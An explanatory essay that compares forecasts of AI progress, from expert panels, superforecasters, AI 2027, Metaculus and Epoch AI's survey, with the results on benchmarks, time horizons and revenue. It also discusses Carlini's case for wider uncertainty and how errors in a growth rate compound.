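The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI specialists, economists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

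That score comes from one quarter's set of problems, and models may do worse on later sets. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, while the forecast of 14% amounts to about two. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 problems about 5% of the time. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain a single model's score, though it is a more plausible explanation for the best score among many models. The reader added that earlier models had solved only one problem each but three between them, so GPT-5.2 solved just two that no earlier model had solved. The forecast was still too low, because the question counts the best score on any set.

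The panel also underestimated time horizons, the length of task that models can complete. In April 2026 the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours.

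Growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months. That was the average pace METR had measured since 2019, but since 2024 the horizon had been doubling roughly every three to four months. The experts were in effect forecasting a return to the slower trend. They could therefore be surprised in 2026 without any new break in the trend, because the faster pace had simply continued.

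For AGI, the panel's median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. To count as AGI, a system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Under a looser definition, some people think that AGI has already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers, in which 22% said that AI could already do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are hard to grade if researchers can't agree on whether it already has.

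### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025. AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress that year had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change expected within 12 months would take about 18. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation also rose later than predicted, though its annualised revenue was slightly higher, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

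The 65% depends on how the team averaged the results. The mean of the 15 individual predictions was 75% and the median 84%, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the team preferred to average by category. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% and used 75% as a working figure. It had stopped counting some older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, which may partly explain the increase. By then its largest error was about public attention to AI, which, in the poll it used, had grown much less than predicted. Team member Eli Lifland wrote in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario.

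A scenario is not quite the same as a forecast. Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for an AI that could outperform the best human programmers was 2030, well after the date in the scenario. The team's dates became later during 2025, then earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The team's forecasts are now conditional on development going as fast as technically possible. Deliberate delays such as Anthropic's would therefore not count against the forecasts, which makes them harder to refute.

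Metaculus forecasters, who had done well on MATH and MMLU, also seem to have been too optimistic about a broader milestone. For much of 2023 and 2024, their median date for the first "weakly general" AI was around 2026 or 2027, but by July 2026 it had moved to August 2028. The question requires a single system to pass a fixed list of tests, so the date can move later either because progress is slow or because nobody gives a capable model those tests. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* puts the community's median for Metaculus's more demanding definition of AGI at 2033 as of February 2026.

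Some individuals were much further off. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Musk's claim mostly false and Taelin's false.

### The same forecasters, right and wrong

These records are hard to compare because different people answered different questions. A survey of 421 people about progress in 2025 avoids that problem. They answered around the start of the year, and most had found the survey through a newsletter or social media. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, much earlier than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the first three figures in each row below, and the last column divides the actual gain by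 the expected one.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
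| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 227% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

On the benchmarks, the forecasters were nearly right twice, too low twice and too high once. Their errors on revenue and public opinion were much larger. The starting figure for revenue was out of date, but that doesn't explain the whole error. Even if they had known the true figure at the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, and expected it to triple, they would have predicted only $19 billion. Epoch AI suggests that people predict real-world effects less well partly because they have less good data to extrapolate from. Revenue is the closest of these measures to uptake, and even people who expected very rapid AI progress underestimated it by almost half.

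Forecasts for 2026 have been similarly uneven. In mid-August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed ten predictions made in January, with help from two AI models. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of the predictions, and several systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Video and practical organisation were roughly on schedule, and no AI was close to planning a wedding for 100 guests by itself. Overall, milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted.

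A forecast can also fail because of a single component. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on a long-range forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. She came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power each dollar would buy. But she assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, while the retrospective puts the true figure at 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at her rate and 243-fold at the retrospective's. She had based her estimate mainly on an older image-recognition task where most of the easy gains had already been made.

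Timing seems to be harder to predict than direction, as it was in the replay experiments with bacteria. The State of AI Report, an annual review by investors, finds this in its own record. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It counted this as a miss in 2024, but spending later exceeded that amount.

### How wide the error bars should be

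In March 2025, a week before he joined Anthropic, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini argued in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that everyone should be much less certain about where language models are going (Carlini, 2025). He wrote that he would not be surprised if they outperformed human experts at most economically useful intellectual work within three to five years. He also would not be surprised if, in five years, they had become cheaper and better only in ordinary ways. He thought something in between was more likely.

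Carlini's first reason is that his own predictions were wrong. Until about 2021 he considered language models fun toys with no practical use, and he was sure that training a model to predict the next piece of text could never produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. Critics have since proposed other limits, and models have passed several of them. Carlini argues that physics explains why no tower can reach the Moon, but no comparable law explains why language models must stop improving at any particular point.

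He argues that progress could plateau for lack of money. NASA received 0.1% of the US federal budget when it began in 1958, and its share grew about fortyfold in seven years. The share then halved over the next five years, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, though someone extrapolating from the early growth might have expected a Moon base and people on Mars. Language models also depend on fast-growing spending, so a similar reversal could end their present trend even without a technical obstacle.

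Carlini saw a possible sign of a plateau in GPT-4.5, a very expensive model that was only slightly better than GPT-4 on most benchmarks. No plateau had appeared by September 2026, when the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising by about 14 points a year. But the five years he considered run until 2030, so the slower of his two futures is still possible.

One could object that wide error bars are too safe, because someone who allows for everything is never wrong. The 2025 survey also suggests that people can forecast some benchmarks quite closely a year ahead. Both points are compatible with Carlini's advice, because small errors in a growth rate compound. Suppose a forecaster knows that time horizons will keep doubling at a steady rate, but not whether they will double every four months or every seven:

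| Years ahead | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Ratio between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3-fold | 8-fold | 2.4 |
| 3 | 35-fold | 512-fold | 14 |
| 5 | 380-fold | 33,000-fold | 86 |

Even though the trend never breaks, the forecaster would be roughly right about next year but would know almost nothing about five years from now. AI can therefore develop continuously and still be unpredictable over the periods that matter for laws or careers.

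Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and roughly half from each expert's own uncertainty. A reader who consults only one expert will therefore get too narrow a range, even if that expert admits to being unsure.

The Hypermind forecasters' worst mistake on MATH was also that their range was too narrow. Their central estimate would have looked fine until the last day, but they gave almost no probability to a score of 50%, although there was a precedent for such a leap. As a commenter on Steinhardt's results pointed out, the best score on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release.
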